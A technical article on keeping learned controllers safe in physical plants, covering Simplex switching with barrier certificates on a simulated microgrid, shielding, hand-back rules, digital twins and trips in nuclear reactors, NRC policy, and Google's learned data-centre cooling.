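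A barrier certificate is a function h that gives every state of the plant a number, positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the other side. It must satisfy three conditions:

h(x) ≥ 0 at every safe state x

h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x

dh/dt ≥ −σ(h(x)) at every state x when the fallback is in control

Here σ is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The last condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it gets there. A plant that starts with h above zero therefore never crosses the boundary while the fallback is in control.

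On the 5-metre tank, let h again be 5.0 minus the level, and let σ(h) be 0.5h per minute. A fallback that can continuously adjust the inlet valve satisfies the last condition if it limits the level's rise to 0.5 metres a minute at 4 metres, 0.1 at 4.8 metres and zero at 5.0. On a plant with momentum, h has to depend on speed as well as position, as the quadrotor's safety function did.

The hard part is finding h. Damare and colleagues start with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the fallback brings the plant towards its target. Under the fallback, the plant therefore never leaves a region where the function is below a fixed value. The largest such region inside the voltage limits gives a first certificate, which an algorithm then enlarges and reshapes. The algorithm works only on polynomial equations, and the grid's equations contain sines and cosines, so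 the researchers first rewrite them exactly as polynomials in other coordinates.

### From certificate to switch

The certificate covers the plant only while the fallback is in control. The decision module also has to know what the learned controller's next command would do to h. Damare and colleagues estimate this with a Taylor series, which extrapolates from the present value of h and its rates of change:

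ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + …

Here η is the length of a control step, and h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of h if the plant receives the proposed command. The series stops after a few terms, so the estimate is slightly wrong, and λ is the largest this error could be anywhere in the plant's operating range. The decision module hands over if ĥ − λ is zero or less. It also hands over if the state could leave the operating range within one step, because λ is valid only inside that range.

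Suppose h is 0.020 and the proposed command would make it fall by 3 per second. In a step of 3.2 milliseconds it would lose 0.0096. If h″ is never larger than 200, λ is 200 × 0.0032²/2, or about 0.001. After the step, h would be at least 0.0094, so the module allows the command. One step later h is 0.010. The estimate for the next step is 0.0004, which is still positive, but subtracting λ makes it negative, so the fallback takes over.

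The 2022 proof has a small gap. It treats ĥ − λ as a lower limit on h throughout the step, although the formula estimates h only at the end of the step. In principle, h could dip below zero and recover within the 3.2-millisecond step.

The method's main advantage is speed. At each step, earlier designs that combined Simplex with barrier certificates computed every state the plant could reach in the next step. On the microgrid, the certificate is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, which a small processor can evaluate almost instantly.

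### The simulated grid

A microgrid is a group of local power sources and consumers that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. Damare and colleagues simulated one with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery on RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses. They required the output voltage of the solar panels' inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current, to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts (465.6 to 494.4 volts).

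The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to changes in power. The learned controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It learned by trial and error from a million simulated steps, which took about two hours. During training it received a penalty of 1,000 for any command that would have triggered a handover, a reward of 100 for holding the voltage very close to the target, and a smaller penalty that grew with the deviation in all other cases.

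The researchers ran both controllers from the same 100 starting states in each of three configurations. The table gives the average time the voltage took to settle within 1 volt of the target, and its average deviation after that.

| Configuration | Settling time, learned | Settling time, fallback | Deviation, learned | Deviation, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the main grid, solar only | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
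| Island, solar and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Island, solar, diesel and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The learned controller settled about a third faster than the certified one, and the decision module never intervened in these runs. An unnecessary handover on this grid would add only about 35 milliseconds of settling time and less than half a volt of error. When the fallback performs this well, engineers can use a cautious switching rule.

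To measure how cautious the rule was, the researchers replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs with only the solar panels connected, the fallback took over at 492.1 volts on average, 2.3 volts below the limit. Without a handover, the voltage would have passed the limit about three steps (9 milliseconds) later.

They also searched for inputs that would make the neural network fail. Starting from 100,000 states in each configuration, an attack algorithm found 8, 6 and 5 small input changes that led the network to issue an unrecoverable command. All 19 caused a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did when the decision module was active. This confirms that the software carries out the handover correctly. The test does not cover an attacker who falsifies the decision module's readings, which would make the module calculate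 h for the wrong grid state.

The network ran on a computer off campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control step, so every command arrived one step late. The delay can make the learned controller perform worse, but it does not weaken the safety argument, because the module checks each command on arrival against the latest state.

### Equations that are only approximately right

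The 2022 proof assumes that its equations describe the grid exactly, but they did not match even the simulated grid, because the researchers derived the certificate from a simpler model that omits the transmission-line behaviour included in RTDS. In 100 runs under the fallback, the voltages in the two models differed by at most 0.38 volts with the solar panels alone and 1.4 volts with all three sources. With the solar panels alone, the 2.3 volts between handover and the limit is several times the largest difference. But the proof does not account for this difference, and none of the runs compared had a faulty controller pushing the voltage up.

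The extended version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), allows for approximate equations with a known error bound. According to a Stony Brook University notice for an event about the work (2023), this required changing the definitions of the certificate and the switching condition, as well as the method for deriving the certificate.

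A simple calculation shows how an error bound enters the certificate. Suppose the plant's state changes at a rate that differs from the equations by at most ε, and the slope of h is never steeper than G. The rate of change of h can then be wrong by at most Gε, so the fallback has to satisfy the last condition with that much to spare:

calculated dh/dt ≥ −σ(h(x)) + Gε

For the tank, G is 1. If the calculated rise can be wrong by 0.05 metres a minute, the fallback has to keep the calculated rise at or below 0.5h − 0.05. At 4.9 metres it can allow no calculated rise, and above that height the calculated level has to be falling. The switching rule needs a similar correction. If the rate of change of h in the microgrid example could be wrong by 0.5 per second, the module would subtract another 0.0016 for each step and hand over when h fell to 0.0122 instead of 0.0106.

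The extended version also covers plants whose equations change between modes. In 2022 the researchers had to keep the battery discharging throughout each run, because a charging battery follows different equations. Damare and colleagues tested the extended method on a detailed model of a real microgrid, again in simulation. They report that it kept the grid safe during attacks on the neural network, even with only approximate equations, and that it handed over control on average only a few control steps before a violation.

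### When the approximation bound fails

If the real error is larger than the bound, the decision module may overestimate h at the end of the next step and allow a command that makes the grid unrecoverable. The module limits this risk by measuring the state again at every step, so a wrong prediction affects only one decision. Because of these repeated measurements, an error that grows gradually will often trigger an earlier handover.

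The consequences for the fallback last longer. Its certificate guarantees that the voltage will stay within limits only if the grid responds roughly as the equations predict for as long as the fallback is in control. Once the error exceeds the bound, even a timely handover carries no guarantee. A tank's inlet valve can be closed without a model, but a droop controller is certified only for a grid that meets the assumptions of its proof. Outside those assumptions it may well keep the voltage steady anyway, since engineers have used such controllers for years on grids they could not model exactly.

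The decision module does not detect this situation because it never compares its last prediction with what happened. Engineers can add a monitor that makes this comparison, like the one on the Berkeley quadrotor. As with the tank, the certificate then has to tolerate a larger error than the one that triggers the handover, which makes the recoverable region smaller.

Equipment changes are a likely cause of such errors. Damare and colleagues calculated a separate certificate for each configuration and built it into the decision module. In one experiment they disconnected the diesel generator during a run, and the neural network kept the voltage within its narrow tolerance. The certificate for a grid with a diesel generator may not apply to a grid without one, so a decision module in service would have to detect the disconnection and load a different certificate.

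### Checking the fallback plan during operation

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. In their Black-Box Simplex design, the decision module checks a specific plan at every step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then brings the plant to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plant is subject to disturbances, it computes every state that the plan could lead to.
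4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it is not, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

In the 5-metre tank, the level can rise by 0.12 metres per step, and the inflow stops four steps after the command to close the valve. One possible plan is to leave the valve open for one more step and then close it. From 4.40 metres, the level could reach 5.00 metres under this plan, so the module accepts it. From 4.45 metres, the level could reach 5.05 metres, so the module rejects the plan and continues with the stored one, whose next command is to close the valve.

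Both controllers can be wrong, or fail to produce an output, without making the plant unsafe. If the check takes too long, the module abandons it and follows the stored plan. The safety theorem requires a safe plan at the start and a module that accepts only plans that keep the plant safe when their last command is repeated indefinitely. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the learned controller is never overruled if it always issues recoverable commands and the fallback and the module find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

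In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle towards one another. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew unsupervised. With the decision module, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, without any proof of how the networks would behave.

The design suits plants that are safe at rest, because they can follow a plan to stop and stay stopped indefinitely. It is harder to apply to a grid or a reactor that needs continuous control. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it does not respond to new measurements, and the range of states it could lead to widens as the plan gets longer. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the plan in a region where a simple stabilising controller can take over, which again requires a small proof in advance.

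Black-Box Simplex depends on the plant model as much as the certificate does. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their checks assume an accurate model, but do not consider this a heavy burden because conventional control theory assumes the same. The assumption is a serious limitation when model error causes the handover, because the module approved the stored plan using the model that has just failed.

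### Refusing single actions on a chemical reactor

A decision module can transfer control for as little as one step. It rejects an action, lets another controller choose a replacement, and checks the learned controller's next proposal a step later. This arrangement, known as shielding, could suit a chemical reactor, where a stability condition would be used to test each action and model predictive control would supply the replacements.

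Suppose a reactor should run at 350 kelvin and is now at 356. The condition might require each action to reduce the deviation by at least a tenth within a minute, from 6 kelvin to 5.4 or less. If the model's one-minute forecast can be wrong by 0.5 kelvin, the predicted deviation must be at most 4.9. A proposed cooling rate passes if it is predicted to leave a deviation of 4.7 kelvin. If a cheaper rate is predicted to leave 5.2, it fails, and the predictive controller then looks for the best action that meets the condition.

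The condition cannot apply all the way to the target, because at a deviation of 0.5 kelvin the predicted deviation would have to be below zero. Engineers therefore define a narrow band around the target, for instance 1 kelvin on either side. Within this band, the shield accepts any action predicted to leave the temperature no more than 0.5 kelvin from the target. The reactor is then guaranteed to reach the band and stay in it, provided the predictive controller can always find a suitable action.

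The predictive controller uses the same model as the test. If a fouled cooling jacket raises the forecast error to 1 kelvin, an action predicted to leave the reactor 4.9 kelvin from its target may leave it 5.9 kelvin away, hardly closer than before. The shield would accept that action from either controller. An interlock that trips on model error therefore needs a failsafe that does not use the model, such as full cooling or stopping the feed.

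Predictive controllers can also respond too late. Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, simulated one that had to steer around a forbidden region. The path just touched the edge of the region when the controller calculated instantly, but went inside when they added small random delays. They treated the predictive controller as unverified and kept the system safe by switching to a simpler controller with a barrier certificate.

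The way a shield handles unrecoverable commands during training can affect how well a network performs without the shield. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a pole and compared two ways to handle these commands. One replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The other gave the original command a large penalty, trained the network on that and ended the run safely. After a million training steps, they tested the networks without a shield from 1,000 starting states. Every run by the networks trained on replacements ended in an unrecoverable command, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Two different learning algorithms gave the same result.

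This is probably because the networks trained on replacements never received any signal that their own commands were bad. Engineers who train a controller behind a shield should therefore record and penalise the commands that the shield blocks. Otherwise the controller may come to depend on a shield intended for rare emergencies.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback keeps control permanently after a switch, just as a trip latches until a person resets it. Latching is simple and cautious, but a single bad command leaves the plant without its better controller until someone intervenes.

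The opposite extreme is to return control as soon as the learned controller's command is recoverable again. Black-Box Simplex does this, accepting the next safe plan regardless of how many it has just rejected. This can cause chattering, or rapid switching between controllers, which also happened with the quadrotor near the edge of its safe set. Chattering wears out valves and breakers, and each switch can disturb the plant.

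Neural Simplex avoids repeated switching between the controllers by setting a stricter condition for returning control than simply reversing the switching rule. In one version, the decision module simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control only if no new handover would occur in that time. In a simpler version, it waits until the plant is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the module still checks every command after the return. While the certified controller is in charge, the learned controller runs in shadow mode, and its refused commands become training data.

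Damare and colleagues return control when h is at least mη|h′|, meaning h would take at least m steps to reach zero at its present rate of change, and the plant cannot leave its operating range in that time. In the example above, with h changing by 3 per second and m set to 4, the fallback takes over when h is about 0.010 and gives control back at 0.038. On the simulated grid with solar panels only, the fallback kept control for an average of 7 steps when m was 2, 11 when m was 3 and 16 when m was 4.

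The longer stays also improved the retraining. The retrained networks still failed on some of the 19 attacks with m at 2, but resisted all of them with m at 3 or 4, probably because the learning algorithm had more data. The researchers tested the networks on the same attacks they had used for retraining, so the result does not show whether a new attack would succeed.

Wintz and Sanfelice use separate thresholds for leaving the learned controller and returning to it, and prove conditions that guarantee a minimum time between switches. On the tank, if the fallback takes over at 4.52 metres and returns control at 4.00, the level must rise 0.52 metres before the next handover. It rises at most 0.12 metres per step, so this takes at least five steps. Their rule can also return control earlier if the learned controller's command would move the plant away from the limit fast enough.

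One criticism of switching rules that depend on the fastest change possible anywhere in the operating range is that they switch too early. The microgrid rule calculates its margins this way, yet it switched only three steps before a violation. This may be because the rates of change in the grid's equations are linear, so the worst case is close to the typical one. The same rule could be far more restrictive in a reactor where the reaction runs a hundred times faster at the top of the temperature range than at the bottom.

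All these return rules depend on how far the plant is from its limit, which is not sufficient after a trip on model error. Suppose an unmodelled second pump causes the handover on the tank, and the fallback lowers the level to 4.00 metres. The learned controller then resumes control with the same wrong model, and the interlock soon trips again. The return rule should also require the residual to stay within its threshold for some time. Even that is limited evidence, because the fallback may keep the valve nearly closed, and a model that is accurate with the valve closed can still be wrong when it opens.

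If the learned controller can adapt to new conditions, a deadline for recovery is a compromise between latching immediately and returning control automatically. The fallback might run the tank for up to 30 steps while the learned controller updates its model in shadow mode. If the residual stays within its threshold for ten steps in a row in that time, the learned controller takes over again. Otherwise, the switch latches and a person has to investigate.

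Leaving the learned controller in charge until the deadline would require a much larger safety margin. With the second pump running, the level can rise 0.15 metres per step, so a three-step delay would lower the highest safe handover level from 4.40 metres to 3.95. A deadline also needs a limit on the number of times the learned controller can return to control, because one that fails every hour and recovers within 20 steps each time would never miss the deadline.

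## Handing over to a reactor trip: digital twins in nuclear power

A nuclear reactor already has a failsafe that needs no learned model. Its protection system can stop the chain reaction within seconds, and the trip stays latched until operators have dealt with the cause and reset it. If a digital twin is wrong, control can pass to equipment that engineers know well. Engineers still have to decide how large an error justifies a trip, and the reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down.

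### Four channels and two votes

The protection system monitors quantities such as coolant flow, pressure, temperature and neutron flux, which indicates power. A typical design measures each quantity through four channels, each with its own sensor and electronics. Each channel compares its reading with a fixed setpoint. Engineers calculate the setpoint as they do a fuel depot's trip level, by subtracting margins from the safety limit. If power must not exceed 118 percent of its rated value, the instruments may read 4 points too low, and power may rise another 5 points before the trip takes effect, the setpoint can be no higher than 109 percent.

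The reactor trips when two of the four channels vote for it. A single faulty channel can neither shut down a healthy plant nor block a necessary trip, but it changes how many of the other three must vote for a trip. The table assumes that each working channel misses a real danger 1 time in 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting a false vote at any given moment, independently of the others.

| State of the channels | Votes still needed | Missed trips per million dangers | Chance of a spurious trip at a given moment |
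|---|---|---|---|
| All four working | 2 of 4 | 4 | 6 in a million |
| One stuck silent | 2 of 3 | 298 | 3 in a million |
| One stuck voting to trip | 1 of 3 | 1 | 3,000 in a million |

A silent failure in a channel makes a missed trip about 75 times more likely and doesn't show during normal operation, so technicians test the channels regularly. When they find a faulty one, they can set it to vote for a trip until they repair it. The plant is then well protected, but a single false vote from another channel will shut it down.

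These figures no longer hold if the channels share a fault. In a 2026 study cited by Grosvenor and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory identifies software errors common to every identical copy as the main concern about shared faults in digital control systems. If shared software had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling all four channels, that alone would cause 100 missed trips for every million times a trip was needed. Four copies of one learned model would have the same weakness.

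In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Trip signals from two protection channels cut the current, and the rods drop into the core in a few seconds. The rods absorb neutrons, which makes the reactor subcritical, meaning that each generation of fissions is smaller than the one before. A power failure also releases the rods.

After a reactor trips, its fission products keep giving off heat. If the reactor has run at full power for a long time, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power immediately after the trip, a little over 1 percent an hour later and about half a percent after a day. A reactor rated at 280 megawatts of heat would still produce about 18 megawatts at first and more than 1 megawatt the next day. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed but later lost their cooling. A trip therefore has to end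 a learned controller's control of any coolant pumps it runs, as well as the rods. Cooling then has to pass to a system that can work for days without the controller.

### NAMAC: comparing a forecast with a simulated reactor

A trip interrupts the power supply, so operators have reason to try a milder response to a fault first. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), a US research project, recommends such responses and calls for a trip if the plant does not react as predicted. Its test case is a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho with two main coolant pumps.

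NAMAC uses two learned twins. One estimates the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel, which no sensor measures, from readings elsewhere in the reactor. The other forecasts the effect of each available action. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which one pump lost half its speed in 50 seconds. With no response, the fuel reached 698.8 °C, above the 685 °C limit, about 54 seconds after the fault began. Ten seconds into the fault, NAMAC recommended raising the other pump to 150 percent of normal speed. It forecast a peak of 664.1 °C, and the simulated peak was 655.5 °C.

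When the pump slowed faster than in the training data, NAMAC classified a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe. Lin and colleagues expected a component called the discrepancy checker to catch such cases and recommend a trip, but they left it out of this test.

*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes a discrepancy checker connected to the reactor trip. For core power and fuel temperature, the checker calculates the root-mean-square error of the forecast, an average that gives large errors extra weight, and divides it by the quantity's starting value. It trips the reactor if either result exceeds 10 percent. In one worked example, both results stayed below 1 percent. Three of 46 simulated pump faults exceeded the limit, and in all three the pump lost all its torque within ten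 seconds.

Lin and colleagues chose 10 percent only for demonstration, and it would be too loose for a real reactor. The fuel normally runs at about 600 °C, so the checker tolerates an error of 60 °C, but the limit is only 85 °C above normal. The checker could accept a forecast of 630 °C when the true temperature was 689 °C, which is over the limit. It can also miss a large, brief error because it averages errors over time. If the forecast is exact for a minute and then 100 °C too low for 20 seconds, the root-mean-square error is only 50 °C, which is within the tolerance.

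The checks also came late. The first was 90 seconds after the fault began, but in the 2020 simulation the fuel temperature peaked after 54 seconds without intervention. A working interlock would have to compare values continuously. It would also have to allow for start-up, because the forecasting twin needs recent data. Across 5,000 simulated transients, the twin's typical temperature error was about 47 °C with no prior data and about 3 °C with five seconds of data.

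The temperature check has a more basic weakness. No sensor measures the fuel temperature, so the checker compares one learned twin's forecast with the other's estimate. If both are wrong in the same direction, the difference stays small and the checker can miss the error. Only the power check uses a measurement. The researchers used the same simulator to produce the training data and to stand in for the reactor, and they paused it while NAMAC calculated. Their tests therefore did not cover the effects of computing delays or of differences between the simulator and a real reactor.

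Even an accurate forecast can lead to poor advice. NAMAC scores each option partly by how steady it keeps the power, and that score was wrong by more than 20 percent in half of the 46 cases, although only three cases exceeded the checker's limit. The score changes abruptly when power has varied by 10 or 20 percent, so a small forecasting error can move an option into a different class. When the researchers raised those thresholds to 15 and 30 percent, the average scoring error fell almost to zero.

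A physics model offers a more independent comparison. Slides hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe one for a sodium purification system, and differences between the model and the plant help identify faulty components and sensors.

### Correcting the twin of a fluoride-salt reactor

Another response to model error is to correct the model while the plant keeps running. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a 280-megawatt reactor design with solid fuel pebbles and a liquid fluoride-salt coolant. A learned agent sets power targets and schedules pump maintenance. An algorithm called a reference governor then changes any target that would break a limit on pump flow or temperature.

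In its standard form, a reference governor moves the present target v towards the requested target r only as far as the limits allow:

new target = v + κ(r − v)

Here κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the model predicts no violation. Suppose the reactor is at 70 percent power, the agent requests 100 percent, and the model predicts no violation up to 88 percent. Then κ is 0.6, and the plant receives a target of 88 percent. Conventional controllers move the rods to reach this target. The rods can change power by at most 5 percent of full power a minute, so the increase takes almost four minutes.

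That speed limit matters more for safety than the agent's training does. The rods can raise power by only 14 megawatts a minute, however bad the target is, so a protection system that acts in seconds has ample time to trip the reactor.

An ensemble Kalman filter keeps the twin up to date by running many slightly different copies of the model and shifting them towards each new measurement. In a simulated shock test, the filter recalibrated the twin when conditions at the boundary of the plant changed. Lim and colleagues present this as evidence that the twin can adapt in real time.

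The governor still depends on the twin during recalibration. Suppose a shock leaves the twin's temperature forecast 20 °C too low and each update halves the error. If the governor keeps a margin of 5 °C, the error exceeds that margin until the second update. An interlock would have to restrict the agent until the residuals, taken before each correction, were small again. NAMAC would trip on a large enough discrepancy, which is safer but shuts down a plant that the filter might have kept running.

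No plant of this design exists, so a more detailed simulator stood in for the reactor. During transients it advances in steps of about five seconds, which is longer than a rod drop takes in many reactors. The shock test therefore provides little evidence about the fastest faults.

### GURU's microreactor

Grosvenor and colleagues propose reducing the learned model's authority as its error rises. They all work for MSBAI, which builds GURU and owns its software. They apply the idea to a transportable reactor design that produces about 100 kilowatts of heat and could run with no crew on site, under a remote supervisor. Rotating drums around the core control its power. Most of each drum reflects neutrons back into the core, and one sector absorbs them.

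The planned sequence is as follows:

1. A learned model proposes a drum movement and predicts the resulting state.
2. Software compares the prediction with the live reactor. If the error passes a threshold, the proposal loses its eligibility to act.
3. A simplified physics model with certified error bounds simulates about 100 variations of the movement. It rejects any action that would break a hard limit on reactivity, temperature or cooling, however highly the learned model ranked it.
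4. If the reactor leaves the conditions for which the physics model is certified, the system applies the most cautious certified bounds and drives the core to a subcritical state. A conventional protective system takes over, and the supervisor receives an alert.

The 100 variations protect against uncertain values, such as a heat-transfer rate that may be 5 percent lower than assumed, but not against an effect that the equations leave out. All 100 would then be wrong in the same way, as the learned models were in Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test.

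Even the most cautious certified bounds are not guaranteed to hold once the reactor has left the conditions they were certified for. The better final action is to turn every control drum's absorbing side towards the core, because this is a fixed command that needs no forecast.

Most of this sequence is still a plan.

| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Detailed neutron-physics code | Compared with published reactor and shielding benchmarks |
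| Drum controller | Simulated with simplified physics and a single core temperature |
| Anomaly detector | Tested on reference microreactor data with injected disturbances |
| Removing authority as error rises | Designed |
| Physics model that can veto drum movements | Research target |
| Alert and handover to a human supervisor | Designed |

The physics code did well on its benchmarks. For HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor, it calculated a multiplication factor (the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one) of 1.01369. The measured value was 1.01310. The difference was 59 pcm, or hundred-thousandths, and the test's limit was 500 pcm.

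For a controller, 500 pcm is a very large error. In a uranium-fuelled reactor running steadily, an unplanned addition of 59 pcm would double the power in a little over a minute. An addition of 500 pcm would double it in about a second, until heating slowed the reaction. Engineers can calibrate away a constant error once a reactor is running, because they know which drum position keeps it steady. But matching the model to one starting condition doesn't show how well it predicts changes when the drums turn, so engineers need a separate bound on that error.

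### What the detector measured

GURU's detector is a world model that predicts the next numerical summary of the reactor's measurements. Grosvenor and colleagues trained it only on normal microreactor data, then injected false temperature readings, changes in heat removal and power oscillations. The detector's anomaly score rose during each disturbance and fell back afterwards.

The researchers compared the world model with other methods, including four standard anomaly detectors, a general forecasting model and language models that received the data in a prompt. The standard detectors also caught many of the disturbances, especially those that directly shifted a measured value, while the language models were less reliable. The researchers call the test a "sanity check", not a deployment-grade result. The test gives little reason to prefer the world model to a simple detector for obvious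 faults.

They also tried four ways to turn the world model's output into a score. Two used its prediction error, but the best balance between catching disturbances and avoiding false alarms came from a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far the present data lie from the most similar normal examples. This complicates the safety design, which relies on prediction error to decide when to take control away from the learned model.

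The two scores can disagree. If the reactor runs at an unusual but safe power level and the model forecasts it correctly, the nearest-neighbour score may be high while the prediction error is low. If conditions look familiar but a drum responds more weakly than usual, the forecast may be wrong while the nearest-neighbour score stays low. The nearest-neighbour score is a distance between summaries and has no physical unit, so engineers cannot subtract it from a temperature limit as they can ε.

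### Abrupt transients

Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that the world model's theoretical guarantees weaken in abrupt transients, when the detector matters most. These guarantees concern identifiability, meaning that the numbers in the model's summary correspond to real properties of the reactor. The researchers therefore use the prediction error as a warning. When it rises, the system bases its decisions on the physics model instead of the learned one.

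This works if the error rises, because a large error is evidence of a problem whether or not any theorem applies. But the error measures the difference between two summaries, the one the world model predicted and the one it computes from the new measurements. If the model gives a dangerous new state almost the same summary as a familiar one, the predicted and computed summaries may agree and the error may stay low. Separately comparing predictions with measurements in degrees or kilowatts would help catch this.

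Speed is the other difficulty. If a fault adds 500 pcm of reactivity, power can rise many times over while a detector waits for three bad samples, one second apart, so a fixed limit on neutron flux should act first. A model-error trip is more useful for slow faults, such as a heat pipe that gradually loses capacity while power remains normal. Designers can get both benefits by letting the twin trip the reactor early but not delay or block the fixed trips.

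### The US regulator's position

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has not ruled out AI in safety systems. The NRC says an October 2024 gap assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found the framework "generally sufficient to accommodate AI", with some areas that need clarification. Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the assessment, found potential gaps in 71 guides.

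Grosvenor and colleagues write that, under the assessment, models in safety-significant roles are expected to be physics-based. A summary by Nuclear Engineering International supports a narrower reading, in which the regulations generally leave the method of calculation open but call for physics-based models in two cases, emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of materials. In other cases, an applicant could propose a learned model but would still have to show that it is safe.

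Many of the gaps concern the role of people. Some guides assume an operator or technician will carry out an action, and the assessment did not settle whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to operators. Safety systems were expected to undergo full testing, including tests of software malfunctions and fail-safe design. The assessment also called for ways to detect inputs very different from the training data, identify anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. A model-error interlock does some of this, though the assessment does not prescribe one.

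*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that a group of NRC staff preferred various forms of guidance. New rulemaking was among its least preferred options, along with leaving everything unchanged and relying on industry standards. The group also noted that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether a submission is complete. As of October 2026, NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed a strategic plan and a public workshop among the agency's achievements, but no new guidance for AI in reactor control.

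Models that keep learning from new data may be especially hard to assess, because an error bound measured before approval may no longer apply if the model changes afterward. The definition of AI that the British nuclear regulator published with its US and Canadian counterparts covers both these models and fixed ones (ONR, 2024).

In May 2026, the NRC proposed a separate licensing framework for microreactors, Part 57. Grosvenor and colleagues report that it explicitly anticipates autonomous operation. A program with fixed rules can also run a reactor without a crew, so anticipating autonomous operation does not amount to accepting a learned controller. An applicant who wanted to use a learned controller would still need evidence for its error bound, and evidence that the shutdown and cooling system works when the error exceeds that bound.

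## Learned control in service: data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

Learned controllers already run data-centre cooling and parts of chemical plants, where mistakes usually do less harm than they would in a reactor. Google and the Japanese company ENEOS Materials have each described how control can be taken away from a learned controller. In their accounts, the handover depends on plant limits and on operators. None describes one triggered by prediction error.

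### Google's five-minute cycle

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned system that recommended settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of Google's data centres. Operators carried out the recommendations by hand and found that this took too much effort, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The companies then let the system control the equipment directly. It repeats this cycle every five minutes:

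1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that would break the operators' safety constraints. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints, then carries it out.

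The local check prevents a bad forecast from pushing a setting outside its permitted range, but it may still pass a setting that is wrong for the conditions. For example, a water temperature of 10 °C could be permitted but too warm for a hot afternoon with busy servers.

Gamble and Gao do not explain how the software calculates its confidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for a later system with a similar algorithm. They train ten neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting values, and measure how much the forecasts differ. To test an action against an upper limit, they add the standard deviation of the ten forecasts to their average. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and the average forecast is 6.8 °C. The software allows the action if the standard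 deviation is 0.3 °C, because the total is 7.1 °C, but discards it if the standard deviation is 0.6 °C, which brings the total to 7.4 °C. The method gives no protection when all ten networks make the same mistake.

### How Google's system loses control

Software monitors the plant continuously. If the learned controller breaks a safety constraint, the plant switches automatically and smoothly to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its conventional on-site rules. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or explain what happens if the connection to the cloud fails.

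The system discards individual actions when confidence is low, but they do not describe low confidence as a reason to hand over control, or mention a threshold on prediction error. Suppose the water must stay below 10 °C, the networks forecast 7 °C and the sensor reads 9 °C. The forecast was 2 degrees out, but no constraint is broken, so the learned controller stays in charge.

Switching to the failsafe after a constraint is broken works only if the constraint leaves a margin before real harm occurs. Cooling constraints can leave that margin, because slightly warm water or air does not necessarily damage a server immediately. On the 5-metre tank described earlier, the same rule would start closing the valve only when the level had reached its limit.

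### The size of the saving

When direct control began, the cooling plant used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than it had before AI control. Nine months later the saving was about 30 percent, which Gamble and Gao attribute to additional training data. They had restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some of the possible saving for safety. A comparison with past performance cannot fully separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites.

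Google's best-known figure dates from 2016, when it reported that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites this figure, but warns that such savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

It is unclear how widely Google uses the 2018 system today. Google reports a fleet-wide power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning its data centres used 9 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 units used for computing. That ratio reflects building design and equipment as well as control software. Even if all 9 units went to cooling, better control that cut cooling energy by a further 30 percent would reduce total energy use by only about 2.5 percent.

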